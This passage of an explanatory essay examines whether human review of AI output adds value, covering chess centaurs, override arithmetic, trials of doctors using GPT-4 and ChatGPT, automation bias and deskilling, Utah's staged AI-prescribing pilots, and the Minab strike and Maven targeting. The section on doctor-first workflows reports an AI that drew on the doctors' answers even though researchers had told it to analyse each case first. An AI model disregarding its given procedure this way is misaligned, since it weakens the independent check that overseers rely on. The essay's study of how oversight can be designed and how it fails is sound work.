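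So 2007 is too early as a general date for when people stopped helping. A machine alone could top a large freestyle field that year, but people remained useful for longer in games that gave them more time to investigate. They probably still helped in some timed games until at least 2014, and in correspondence games until around 2020.

### Nearly every correspondence game is now a draw

The 32nd world correspondence final (2020–2022) had 136 games. The forum thread *32nd iccf wc statistics* counts 119 draws and 17 decisive games, 13 of them lost by one player. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) reports that this player seems to have forfeited nearly all his games, and finds just one ordinary win among the 120 games that did not involve him. Edwards took the title with two wins, one against an opponent who made a clerical error in registering a move and the other against the player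 who forfeited. Edwards spent thousands of hours trying to win a third game, which he drew.

The next final had 126 draws and only 10 wins, all of which resulted from a former champion's sudden death (Tani 2025, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*). The ten players who received those wins shared the world title. By August 2026, players had finished 54% of the games in the following final, and all were draws, according to Tani's 2026 report.

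These draws show that better research or judgment now hardly ever wins a game between top correspondence players. Two nearly perfect players should draw anyway, so the draws aren't evidence that people make the engines' play worse. No engine enters these finals by itself, so there is nothing to compare the human-engine pairs with.

### What an override is worth

An override helps if it replaces a wrong answer with a right one, and hurts if it does the reverse. When each question has one right answer, the effect is easy to calculate:

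final accuracy = AI accuracy + AI errors the human catches − right answers the human spoils

The team's accuracy is a + (1 − a)c − as, where a is the AI's accuracy, c is the share of its errors that the human corrects, and s is the share of its right answers that the human overturns.

Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time, and its human partner corrects 30% of its errors but overturns 5% of its right answers. In 1,000 decisions, the human corrects 30 of the AI's 100 errors and overturns 45 of its 900 right answers. The pair is right 88.5% of the time, slightly less often than the AI alone. This gap widens if the AI improves while the human's rates of correcting and overturning stay the same.

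| AI alone | Errors caught (points) | Right answers spoiled (points) | Human and AI together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | +3 × 2 = 6.0 | 4.0 | 82.0% |
| 90% | 3.0 | 4.5 | 88.5% |
| 98% | 0.6 | 4.9 | 93.7% |
| 100% | 0 | 5.0 | 95.0% |

This human improves the result only if the AI's accuracy is below c/(c + s), or about 86%. With the 98% AI, the same human would help only if they spoiled fewer than about one in 160 right answers. The formula leaves out how much harm each error does, unlike the earlier calculation for the chief executive.

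A sensible person would also override the AI less often as it improved. Someone who never overrides it neither improves nor worsens its choice of moves, but can still click on the wrong square by mistake.

In *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) describe the human in this position as an "asymmetric error channel", who has ever fewer chances to improve the machine's choice but still has plenty to spoil it. If the human in the example is right 80% of the time without help, working with the 98% AI raises that to 93.7%. They warn that a study comparing only the assisted and unassisted human would report a large benefit, although the AI would have done better alone. They cite a meta-analysis in which AI help improved people's performance on average, but people working with AI did not, on average, outperform the better of the human or the AI alone.

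Shoresh and Loewenstein's experiment suggests that the human becomes useless for some reason other than the engine having no important errors left to catch. They formed simulated teams from Maia, a program that imitates a strong amateur, and Leela, an engine that learned by playing against itself. Whenever the two disagreed about a move, a third program chose between them, much as a human integrator would.

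When the two partners were of similar strength, Maia alone scored 40% against the opposing engine and Leela alone scored 35%, counting a draw as half a win. With a much stronger engine as integrator, the team scored 50% at best, though that engine could have scored 94% by playing the games itself. Another integrator had used the results of earlier games to learn where each partner did better. It reached 54% without seeing the proposed moves. Knowing the partners' strengths helped more than chess skill did, as with the two amateurs in 2005.

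The researchers then paired Maia with stronger versions of Leela. Both integrators still helped when the gap was modest, but neither did in the two more unequal teams. An idealised integrator, which could simulate the rest of the game including the opponent's replies, still gained considerably from Maia's suggestions, though it used them sparingly. Even the unequal teams therefore had a few valuable overrides available, but the realistic integrators could not find enough of them. Maia chose its moves without looking ahead, so a human player with time to analyse might do better.

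### A game with an agreed goal

Ciancarini and Pareschi think people can still be valuable for setting objectives, choosing tools and handling exceptions after they stop improving individual moves. Chess is a poor test of the first, because its rules already set the objective. The health ministry's team, by contrast, would still have to choose its aims with a better forecasting service.

Chess also makes it unusually easy to discover that a human is doing harm. The rules stay fixed, a game ends within hours, and programmers can run thousands more under the same conditions. Trials of doctors with AI can sometimes come close by using cases with a known diagnosis, but a ministry gets one epidemic at a time and may never learn whether an override was right. Without good estimates of c and s, it could keep a harmful human check for years or drop a useful one.

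Even correspondence players have had to reconsider what should count as success. *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) reports that draws now make up around 98% of games in many tournaments, and describes a trial of a new scoring system to separate the players. A player who draws with extra material gets three points and the opponent one, instead of two each. One reader objected that this would make players more cautious and drive sacrifices out of the game. Engines can play under either system, but the players have to decide which kind of chess they want.

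## Doctors using diagnostic AI: whether people know when to overrule it

Unlike chess players, doctors may never learn whether an override was a mistake, because a patient who recovers might have recovered anyway. Researchers avoid this problem by using written cases or scans whose right answers they already know. They have some doctors work with an AI and others without one, and can also test the AI alone. This has made medicine the best-measured example of experts judging an AI's output.

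### GPT-4 outscored the doctors who used it

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) describe a trial with 50 doctors in the United States. Half the doctors, chosen at random, could use GPT-4, the language model then behind the paid version of ChatGPT, and all of them could use their normal reference sources. Each doctor had an hour for up to six cases. The cases came from real patients but had never been made public, so GPT-4 could not have learned them in training. For each case, the doctor named three possible diagnoses, listed the evidence for and against each, chose the most likely one and suggested up to three next steps. Other doctors graded the answers without knowing whose they were.

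The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so a doctor who copied its answers would have done far better than the typical doctor who consulted it.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the doctors. The researchers had refined their own prompt for GPT-4, while nine of the 25 doctors in the GPT-4 group had used ChatGPT once or never. GPT-4 also received a ready-made summary of each case, but in a clinic someone has to gather that information from the patient. GPT-4's score comes from only three runs. Its estimated lead over the doctors without AI was 16 points, but the true lead could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 30.

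In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on doctors and diagnostic AI, Sánchez (2026) points out that Goh and colleagues did not measure why the doctors lost so much of GPT-4's advantage. The doctors may have asked it poor questions, or they may have held to their first diagnosis and rejected correct suggestions. Training in writing prompts could help with the first problem but not the second.

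### The stronger partner knows better when to disagree

Other people who work with AI have the same difficulty. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, in medicine and many other fields. Every experiment had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the pair scored 0.64 standard deviations above people working alone, but 0.23 below whichever partner was better by itself. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores vary.)

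When people were better at the task than the AI, people and AI together outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, they fell 0.54 standard deviations short of the AI alone.

One research team found that people using an AI did better than the AI alone on one task and worse on another. The experimental design was the same for both tasks, and the AI was right 73% of the time in each. People classified photographs of birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. By the override formula from chess, they must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors to reach 90%. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people were right only 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone.

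Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. Another reason is arithmetic. Suppose an AI is right in 90% of cases and a doctor in 80%, and their errors are unrelated. In 26 cases out of 100, only one of them will be right, the AI in 18 and the doctor in eight. A doctor who always defers to the AI will be right 90% of the time. To do better, the doctor has to overrule the AI correctly more often than incorrectly, but to the doctor all 26 look like cases where the AI disagrees with sound medical judgment. If the AI improves to 98%, there will be about 21 such cases out of 100, and the doctor will be right in fewer than two of them.

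Human-AI pairs beat the better partner working alone by 0.19 standard deviations in tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, but did worse by 0.27 in tasks that involved choosing among fixed options. The gain rests on only 34 results and could be chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task is unlikely to be. Vaccaro and colleagues think that in creative work people can supply the idea while the AI fills in the routine parts. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems they examined, by contrast, a person saw the AI's answer and then made the final decision. In the only three experiments that gave people and AI separate parts of a task in advance, the pairs did slightly better than either partner alone, but there were too few results to rely on.

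These findings apply only partly to the human integrator. Vaccaro and colleagues left out tasks that neither partner can do alone, and planning an epidemic response with three narrow services is such a task. None of the services can produce the whole plan, so the ministry cannot leave the work to the better partner. The findings apply more directly when the ministry's team has to accept or reject a single output, such as a toxicity estimate.

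### Training and a different order of work

Later trials gave doctors more help in using the AI. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial that ran in Pakistan from December 2024 to May 2025 with 58 doctors, all of whom had taken training in AI, including language models. Those who could consult a model scored 71.4% on average, and those who could not scored 42.6%. The gain is much larger than in the American trial, but the training may not explain it, because both groups had taken it and the trial tested only the effect of access to a model. The doctors without a model also scored far lower than their American counterparts, which left more room for improvement.

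*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) kept the cases and scoring used by Goh and colleagues but changed how doctors and AI worked together. The study involved 70 American doctors and a customised version of GPT-4. Some doctors saw the AI's assessment first. The others wrote down their own answers, pasted them into the system and received a summary of where they and the AI agreed and disagreed, with criticisms of both. They then had to keep or revise their answers.

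| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* | 43% | 71% | about 83% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first | 75% | 85% | 87% or 90% |
| Everett and colleagues, doctor first | 75% | 82% | 87% or 90% |

Everett and colleagues report a score for the AI alone of 90% in their summary and 87% in their results. With either figure, the difference between the AI alone and the doctor-AI pairs could be due to chance. The new workflow therefore closed most of the gap that Goh and colleagues had found, but doctors with AI did not outscore the AI alone in any of these trials.

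The doctors who answered first rarely lowered their scores by revising. On the final diagnosis and next steps, their scores rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. But the doctors were mostly using the AI to correct their own mistakes, so these results do not show that they could overrule it when it was wrong.

Asking the doctor first also had an unexpected drawback. The researchers had instructed the AI to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answers, but the transcripts suggested that it was using those answers in its analysis. A second opinion is useful because it may contain different errors, so if the doctor's answers influence the AI, its agreement is weaker evidence that the doctor is right than it appears to be.

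### When the advice is wrong

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan that tested whether doctors catch an AI's mistakes. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate an AI's output critically. Each had six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

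According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the doctors given error-free advice averaged 84.9% and those given advice with planted errors averaged 73.3%, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Since half the second group's cases contained no planted error, the errors probably lowered scores on the other half by about twice as much. The drop may have been larger still among doctors who read the bad advice, because only about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. As Sánchez notes, the trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the course may have reduced the harm even though it did not prevent it.

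Experience only partly protects doctors from following wrong AI suggestions. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong, while very experienced radiologists rated 82% and 46% correctly.

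The radiologists had reason to trust the suggestions. A system that is wrong 30% of the time has only about a 3% chance of getting its first ten answers right, so ten correct answers in a row are fair evidence of a good system. Their trust became miscalibrated because they did not notice that the system had changed. Real systems are rarely wrong this often, but their accuracy can also drop without warning, for instance when a hospital starts treating a different mix of patients.

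An individual doctor would struggle to notice such a drop. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Sánchez argues that doctors could not have worked this out because they see alerts one patient at a time.

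People also neglect their own evidence when the AI fails to mark a problem. In another study that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 sets of images with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI failed to mark, their median detection rate fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. Eye-tracking showed that they looked at the images differently when the prompts were wrong. The images were the same both times, so the missing marks probably made the readers less inclined to search.

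Suppose six in every 1,000 women screened have cancer, and the AI marks 90% of the cancers and 10% of the healthy images. Then only about one in 1,500 unmarked images shows a cancer, compared with one in 167 images overall, so a reader is right to be less suspicious of an unmarked image. But the reader is there mainly to find the cancers the AI missed, and has to stay alert through about 1,500 unmarked images to find one, or more if the AI gets better.

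Wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether other researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert, so this weakness is not specific to AI advice. These experiments do not show how often doctors go wrong in practice, because they contain far more errors than a working system would. More reassuringly, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, reports that a statistical classifier could not distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by doctors who did not. That is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it would not reveal a doctor who gives in to the AI only in the one case in a hundred where it is wrong.

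Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect from showing people either the AI's confidence or an explanation of its reasoning, though Karnofsky expected explanations to help. An explanation can be persuasive even when the AI's answer is wrong.

A warning from a separate source may work better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) describes a trial in which 72 AI-trained doctors could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations again contained serious errors in three of six cases. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each recommendation, its colour set by the average rating from three language models from other families. The paper reports that these doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest.

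This supports Drexler's idea of using AI services to check one another, at least for errors that researchers plant in one model's answers. Natural errors may be harder to catch this way, because models trained on similar material may make the same mistake and turn the light green. A doctor who relies on the light also delegates part of the decision about which outputs to trust.

### Working without the AI again

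AI assistance has its best record where people can easily check its output. In a Swedish screening trial with 105,934 women, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard procedure of two readers, and their reading workload fell by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common. In colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, software can mark possible growths on the screen while the doctor works. In an Italian-led study of 685 patients, Repici and colleagues found that this raised the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%.

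Sánchez hypothesizes that the contrast with the language-model trials arises because a mark on an image is easier to check than a proposed diagnosis. A doctor can look at the marked spot and judge it, whereas checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching it independently. This fits the earlier point that the value of a human check depends on how much easier it is to check an answer than to find one. Marks can still cause harm, as they did when readers overlooked unmarked cancers.

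Even useful AI assistance may weaken the skills of the doctor who receives it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced detection software at the end of 2021. After that, the examination date determined whether the software was on or off. They compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The same 19 doctors worked in both periods, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

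The doctors' adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 184 of the 648 later patients instead of 145.

Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that they did not randomly assign doctors to use AI or avoid it, and that they had no similar centres without the software for comparison. Anything else that changed between autumn and winter could have contributed to the drop in the detection rate. The later patients were somewhat younger, which should lower the rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they did not know why 37% of the patients had come for an examination. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, did not change.

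Budzyń and Romańczyk argue in The Hospitalist that the fall points to a real change in behaviour because it occurred in several centres and among most of the doctors. One careless doctor or unusual clinic is therefore unlikely to explain it, but a seasonal change in the patients could still have affected all four centres.

If the software did cause the fall, the doctors may have got used to waiting for a mark on the screen rather than lost their skill. They had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, and it seems unlikely that they forgot how to recognise an adenoma within three months. The difference matters for the remedy, because a doctor can probably recover lost attention faster than lost skill. Trainees who learn with the software from the start might never acquire the skill, but this study included only experienced doctors.

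A meta-analysis of 20 trials put the average gain from the software at 8.1 percentage points. If doctors lose 6 points whenever it is off, a rough calculation suggests that a hospital using it in fewer than about 43% of examinations would find fewer adenomas overall than before. A hospital that uses it every time would find substantially more, but its doctors would be poor substitutes if the software failed and less able to notice when it missed something.

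### Utah's gradual withdrawal of doctors

A health system can avoid bad overrides by taking the doctor out of the decision. Sánchez describes a trial in which an AI screened 900 people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist reviewing the images at the clinic. The AI detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of the patients without the disease, which met targets the US drug regulator had set in advance.

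On 5 October 2026, the New York company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which its app prescribes acne treatments to adults. The patient fills in a medical questionnaire and scans their face. The app scores the acne and selects one of eight creams and gels, or refers the patient to a doctor. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) puts the price at about $5 a month, compared with $150 to $300 for a typical visit to a dermatologist. The pressure to hand over prescribing here comes more from a shortage of doctors than from rivals. Nolla told 890 KDXU, for *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions*, that the average wait for a dermatologist in Utah is 61 days and that 11 counties have no dermatologist.

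For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 400, the app issues prescriptions itself and physicians review them afterwards. After that, they check only a sample. HealthDay reports a monthly check of at least 10% of prescriptions, while 890 KDXU describes a weekly check. In Drexler's terms, the physicians move from participation to monitoring after 100 patients.

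Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) gives the conditions for moving to the next stage. The app's prescriptions must match the reviewing physicians' judgment at least 95% of the time, and the app must never have missed a "hard stop", meaning a patient who does not qualify for the drug and should be referred to a physician immediately.

This design is good at catching common errors before they harm many patients, but it is less good at catching rare ones, even if the reviewers recognise every error they see.

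| True rate of an error | Chance that it occurs among 100 patients | Chance that it occurs among 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 99% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% |

A hundred patients are also too few to measure the agreement rate precisely. If the app's true rate were 92%, it would still reach 95% in about 18% of samples of 100 prescriptions. Nolla found agreement in more than 96% of cases in its internal tests, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State*. An app with a true rate of 96% would fail the same test about one time in five.

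Some of the physicians' agreement with the app may reflect automation bias rather than the app's accuracy, because a physician who reviews a finished prescription sees the app's answer first, as the doctors in the planted-error trials saw ChatGPT's. Utah could estimate how much by asking some physicians to choose a treatment before they see the app's choice, and by slipping deliberately wrong prescriptions into the review queue and counting how many the physicians stop.

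Even an independent physician has only the evidence the patient supplied. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* lists pregnancy among the conditions that rule out treatment by the app. If a patient does not mention a pregnancy, the physician may miss it as easily as the app does. Later reports from patients are more useful for finding such errors than a physician's review. Patients have weekly follow-up check-ins, and Nolla must report any adverse event to the state within 24 hours.

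When a physician and the app disagree, someone also has to find out which was right. Utah's earlier pilot with Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions, at least sorts disagreements by risk. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that none had been worse than "minor-to-moderate risk". But the early data came from Doctronic's own physicians, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the state has since begun an independent review. In Nolla's pilot, a physician chosen by the state's medical licensing board oversees the reviews.

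In its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), the consumer group Public Citizen objects that human review under such schemes becomes episodic rather than continuous. If physicians review a random 10% of prescriptions, they have a one-in-ten chance of seeing any particular faulty one, and there would have to be 22 faulty ones before they had a 90% chance of seeing at least one. By then most of those patients would have been using the wrong cream for some time. But the sample keeps growing, and after 10,000 patients it would contain 1,000 prescriptions, ten times as many as the physicians approved at the start, so it could reveal rare errors that the first stage had almost no chance of catching. It is also the only one of the three stages that could detect a change in the app or its patients after the 500th patient.

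Finding an error late is usually tolerable with acne creams, because the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. Nolla's chief medical adviser told KSL (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*) that the company is also exploring birth control. Some contraceptive pills can cause blood clots, which are rare but can kill. A review of 500 patients would probably not include any cases.

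## The Minab school strike: target review at the speed of the Maven system

The people who review military targets have to find errors before a strike, because a strike can't be undone. A physician in Utah, by contrast, can correct a faulty prescription after the patient has started using the cream.

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, Iran. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a United Nations fact-finding mission put the death toll at 157, including 123 children. American military records still listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the elite wing of Iran's military. US planners were using the Maven Smart System, software that gathers intelligence and ranks possible targets.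 People from several professions reviewed the site, and none stopped the strike.

The most detailed account is a September 2026 Bloomberg investigation, which drew on officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry. The New Indian Express and Hindustan Times retell its findings. The Pentagon had not published the inquiry by late October, so the public has to rely largely on what unnamed officials told reporters.

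### What Maven does and what people decide

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 with the narrow task of finding objects in drone video. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) recounts that five people could watch drone feeds all day and still miss a lot. Much of what outsiders know about the project comes from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a history of it.

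The data company Palantir's Maven Smart System does far more. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes how it works. The system puts drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents on a single map. In 2024 it drew on 179 sources at Central Command, the headquarters that runs US operations against Iran. Computer-vision models draw yellow boxes around possible targets. When a user selects one, the software proposes aircraft or other weapons that could hit it and ranks them by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can order the attack and watch the result in the same program. Staff used to do this with eight or nine separate systems, moving information between them by hand.

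Language models were added to Maven later, and at the time of the strike it used Anthropic's Claude to scan and summarise documents, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials as saying that the Pentagon relied on Maven in the Iran campaign to identify the top-priority targets and help choose the weapons.

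Each of these components does a fairly narrow job, but Maven also combines their results, so it does much of the integration that the proposal for narrow AI leaves to people. The staff still confirm the AI's labels, choose from the ranked options and give the order. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, promised in March that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot and when. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes this promise together with Cooper's claim that AI can shorten processes from hours or days to seconds.

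### How an outdated record got through every review

The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. Satellite images showed changes at the site going back almost a decade. Walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base, and there was a playground with sports markings. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the site and noted them in a digital intelligence tool. That tool was not linked to the database the military uses to develop targets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). Staff reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but nobody updated the database.

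The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often depends on people entering data by hand. The US Government Accountability Office concluded in 2020 that the database could not meet current needs, and its more automated successor is years behind schedule. In the mid-2010s, some of the targeting data for Syria turned out to be 10 or 20 years old. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, the intelligence agencies needed more than a year to update several thousand outdated targets there.

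None of this involved AI or haste. Albergotti's sources say the compound would have been a "deliberate" target, meaning one that planners select in advance, and that it probably came from a list the US had compiled over decades. Drexler expected people to do well at unhurried decisions of this kind. Yet long before the war began, people had failed to integrate what they knew. Someone had made the right observation, but in more than six years nobody in the military copied it from one system to another to combine it with the target list.

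Diplomatic talks collapsed shortly before the attack, and the Trump administration ordered an overwhelming opening assault. This left staff only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets. Maven cut the work on lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes. EconoTimes reports that, according to Bloomberg's sources, the system included the school site among its recommendations for the first day.

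Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders then reviewed the proposed targets and remained highly confident that the site was military. Five reviews are much better than one only if the reviewers' errors are independent. If each of five reviewers had an independent 50% chance of noticing that a site was a school, all five would miss it only about 3% of the time. But reviewers who all start from the same old record and images have little evidence of a mistake to notice, so the later reviews add almost nothing to the first.

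The military had software that might have helped by comparing old and new satellite images pixel by pixel. Reviewers normally recheck targets in the last day or two before a strike and can request this comparison if something seems odd. Albergotti could not establish whether anyone requested it for Minab. A reviewer who looked only at outdated images had no reason to suspect an error, and so no reason to request the comparison.

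Commanders can also order "target vetting", in which officials examine new imagery and any disagreement about what a target is. US doctrine makes this step optional, although one former senior intelligence official told reporters it would be "unthinkable" to skip it before the first day of a campaign. The Los Angeles Times reports that Central Command vetted targets before the war, but the case has raised doubts about whether commanders followed the procedure properly.

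According to Hindustan Times, officials told Bloomberg that Central Command personnel had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data or for finding gaps in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the mistake. If both accounts are right, the staff relied on the software for checks that its maker considered the military's job. This resembles the automation bias of the breast-screening readers who overlooked unmarked cancers, except that Maven may never have had the function the staff expected, whereas the screening software was supposed to mark cancers.

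The Pentagon has teams that assess the danger to civilians and suggest ways to reduce it, and they might have approached the site differently. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, according to The New Indian Express, and nobody from it looked at the Minab site before the strike. The other reviewers were asking whether a known military site was worth attacking, while a specialist in civilian harm would have started by asking who was likely to be there on a Saturday morning, a school day in Iran.

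### What is still unknown about the AI's part

No published reporting shows that AI chose the school by itself. People had labeled it as military, and people approved the strike. In between, Maven apparently added an existing entry to a list of recommendations, but it is unclear how much that recommendation influenced anyone.

Former military officials told Albergotti in March that humans were to blame, mainly the thousands of people who gather intelligence and build target lists. They thought AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because an internet search or a closer look at satellite images could have revealed the school. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. Albergotti's article appeared months before Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, so it can't establish how much the staff relied on the software. But in both accounts, the original error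 was human.

Claude's role is even less certain. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran*, a legal analysis, cites New York Times reporting that the attack did not necessarily involve Maven's Claude-powered tools. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a person made the final decision. This was his own assessment, not a finding of the inquiry.

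The inquiry was submitted in April. In June, President Trump said it might never be possible to determine fault and that he did not think the United States was to blame. CNN reported that the military had delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to delay publication until after the midterm elections. The UN mission, meanwhile, found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

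Similar mistakes happened before AI. In May 1999, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that July that officers had the wrong location for the intended target, and that the databases that should have revealed the mistake lacked the embassy's current address. Reviewers also missed the error, although an intelligence officer had raised doubts about the target.

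So such a strike could have happened without Maven, but Maven's speed may have made one more likely. CSIS says US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, ten times what they could have struck before Maven. If one record in 500 wrongly labels a civilian building as military, a list of 100 targets has about a one in five chance of including such a building, while a list of 1,000 will include two on average. If planners could have picked only 100 targets, they might also have left out a minor naval building.

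### Seventy-two seconds for each recommendation

According to Manson, the US had struck about 6,000 targets by the tenth day of the war, an average of about 600 a day. She told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the total had reached about 12,000 by early April. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), Manson says Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before language models were added and 5,000 a day afterwards, though processing a target does not mean attacking it.

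Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reports an older, more ambitious goal: Maven and its users would eventually help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. The figure comes from CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition*, a 2024 study of how the army's 18th Airborne Corps helped develop the system. In exercises, a cell of about 20 soldiers using Maven matched the performance of a celebrated targeting cell of more than 2,000 staff from the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

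Suppose 20 reviewers are on duty around the clock and each recommendation goes to one of them. The faster recommendations arrive, the less time a reviewer has for each one.

| Recommendations | Time for each |
|---|---|
| 1,000 a day | 29 minutes |
| 5,000 a day | just under 6 minutes |
| 1,000 an hour | 72 seconds |

In 29 minutes a reviewer could find a recent satellite image and compare it with an old one, while 72 seconds would be enough to read the label and glance at a picture. At that pace, spending ten minutes on a doubtful site would use up the time for about eight recommendations, so the schedule discourages doubt. The last row describes a goal, whereas staff had days to prepare for Minab. Many of the 1,000 decisions would also be simpler than whether to bomb a building.

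CSIS believes Maven can speed up targeting without any loss of rigour or judgment, because it relieves analysts of gathering data. Drew Cukor, the marine colonel who ran Project Maven in its early years, said that people used to spend about 97% of their time collecting information and 3% analysing it. If that was true of the cell in 2003, its 2,000 staff did as much analysis as 60 people doing only analysis. Twenty soldiers who only analyse would then give the same number of targets a third of the attention. Cukor's percentages are surely rough, but they show that the benefit to human judgment depends on whether the military uses the time it saves to study each target for longer, or to strike more targets with fewer people.

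Manson thinks the ability to verify is eroding. She describes an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the system at first but came round to it, and eventually found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared, with little idea why the machine had flagged them. This is one soldier's experience, and Manson does not connect it with Minab. It is also what one would expect of someone who has found the recommendations usually right and cannot check them quickly.

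### Gaza, Syria and Somalia

Two years earlier, reports about Israel's war in Gaza had described an even faster human check. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published accounts by six Israeli intelligence officers in +972 Magazine and Local Call. The officers described a system called Lavender, which rated Gaza's residents by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. They said it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

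The officers said the army had approved widespread use of Lavender after a check of several hundred names found it right about 90% of the time. At that rate, a list of 37,000 would include about 3,700 people who did not belong on it. Confirming that a target was male would catch almost none of these errors. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It said analysts had to examine each target independently.

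If the officers' account is accurate, the errors in Gaza came from the AI's own ratings, and the army knew roughly how common they were. At Minab the error came from a record that people kept and reviewers were confident was right, so more time would have helped only if reviewers had used it to look beyond that record. In both cases the person giving approval had little information that could have contradicted the system. Jon Bateman, a former Pentagon official who interviewed Manson, thinks AI let Israel strike more targets than its military could responsibly process.

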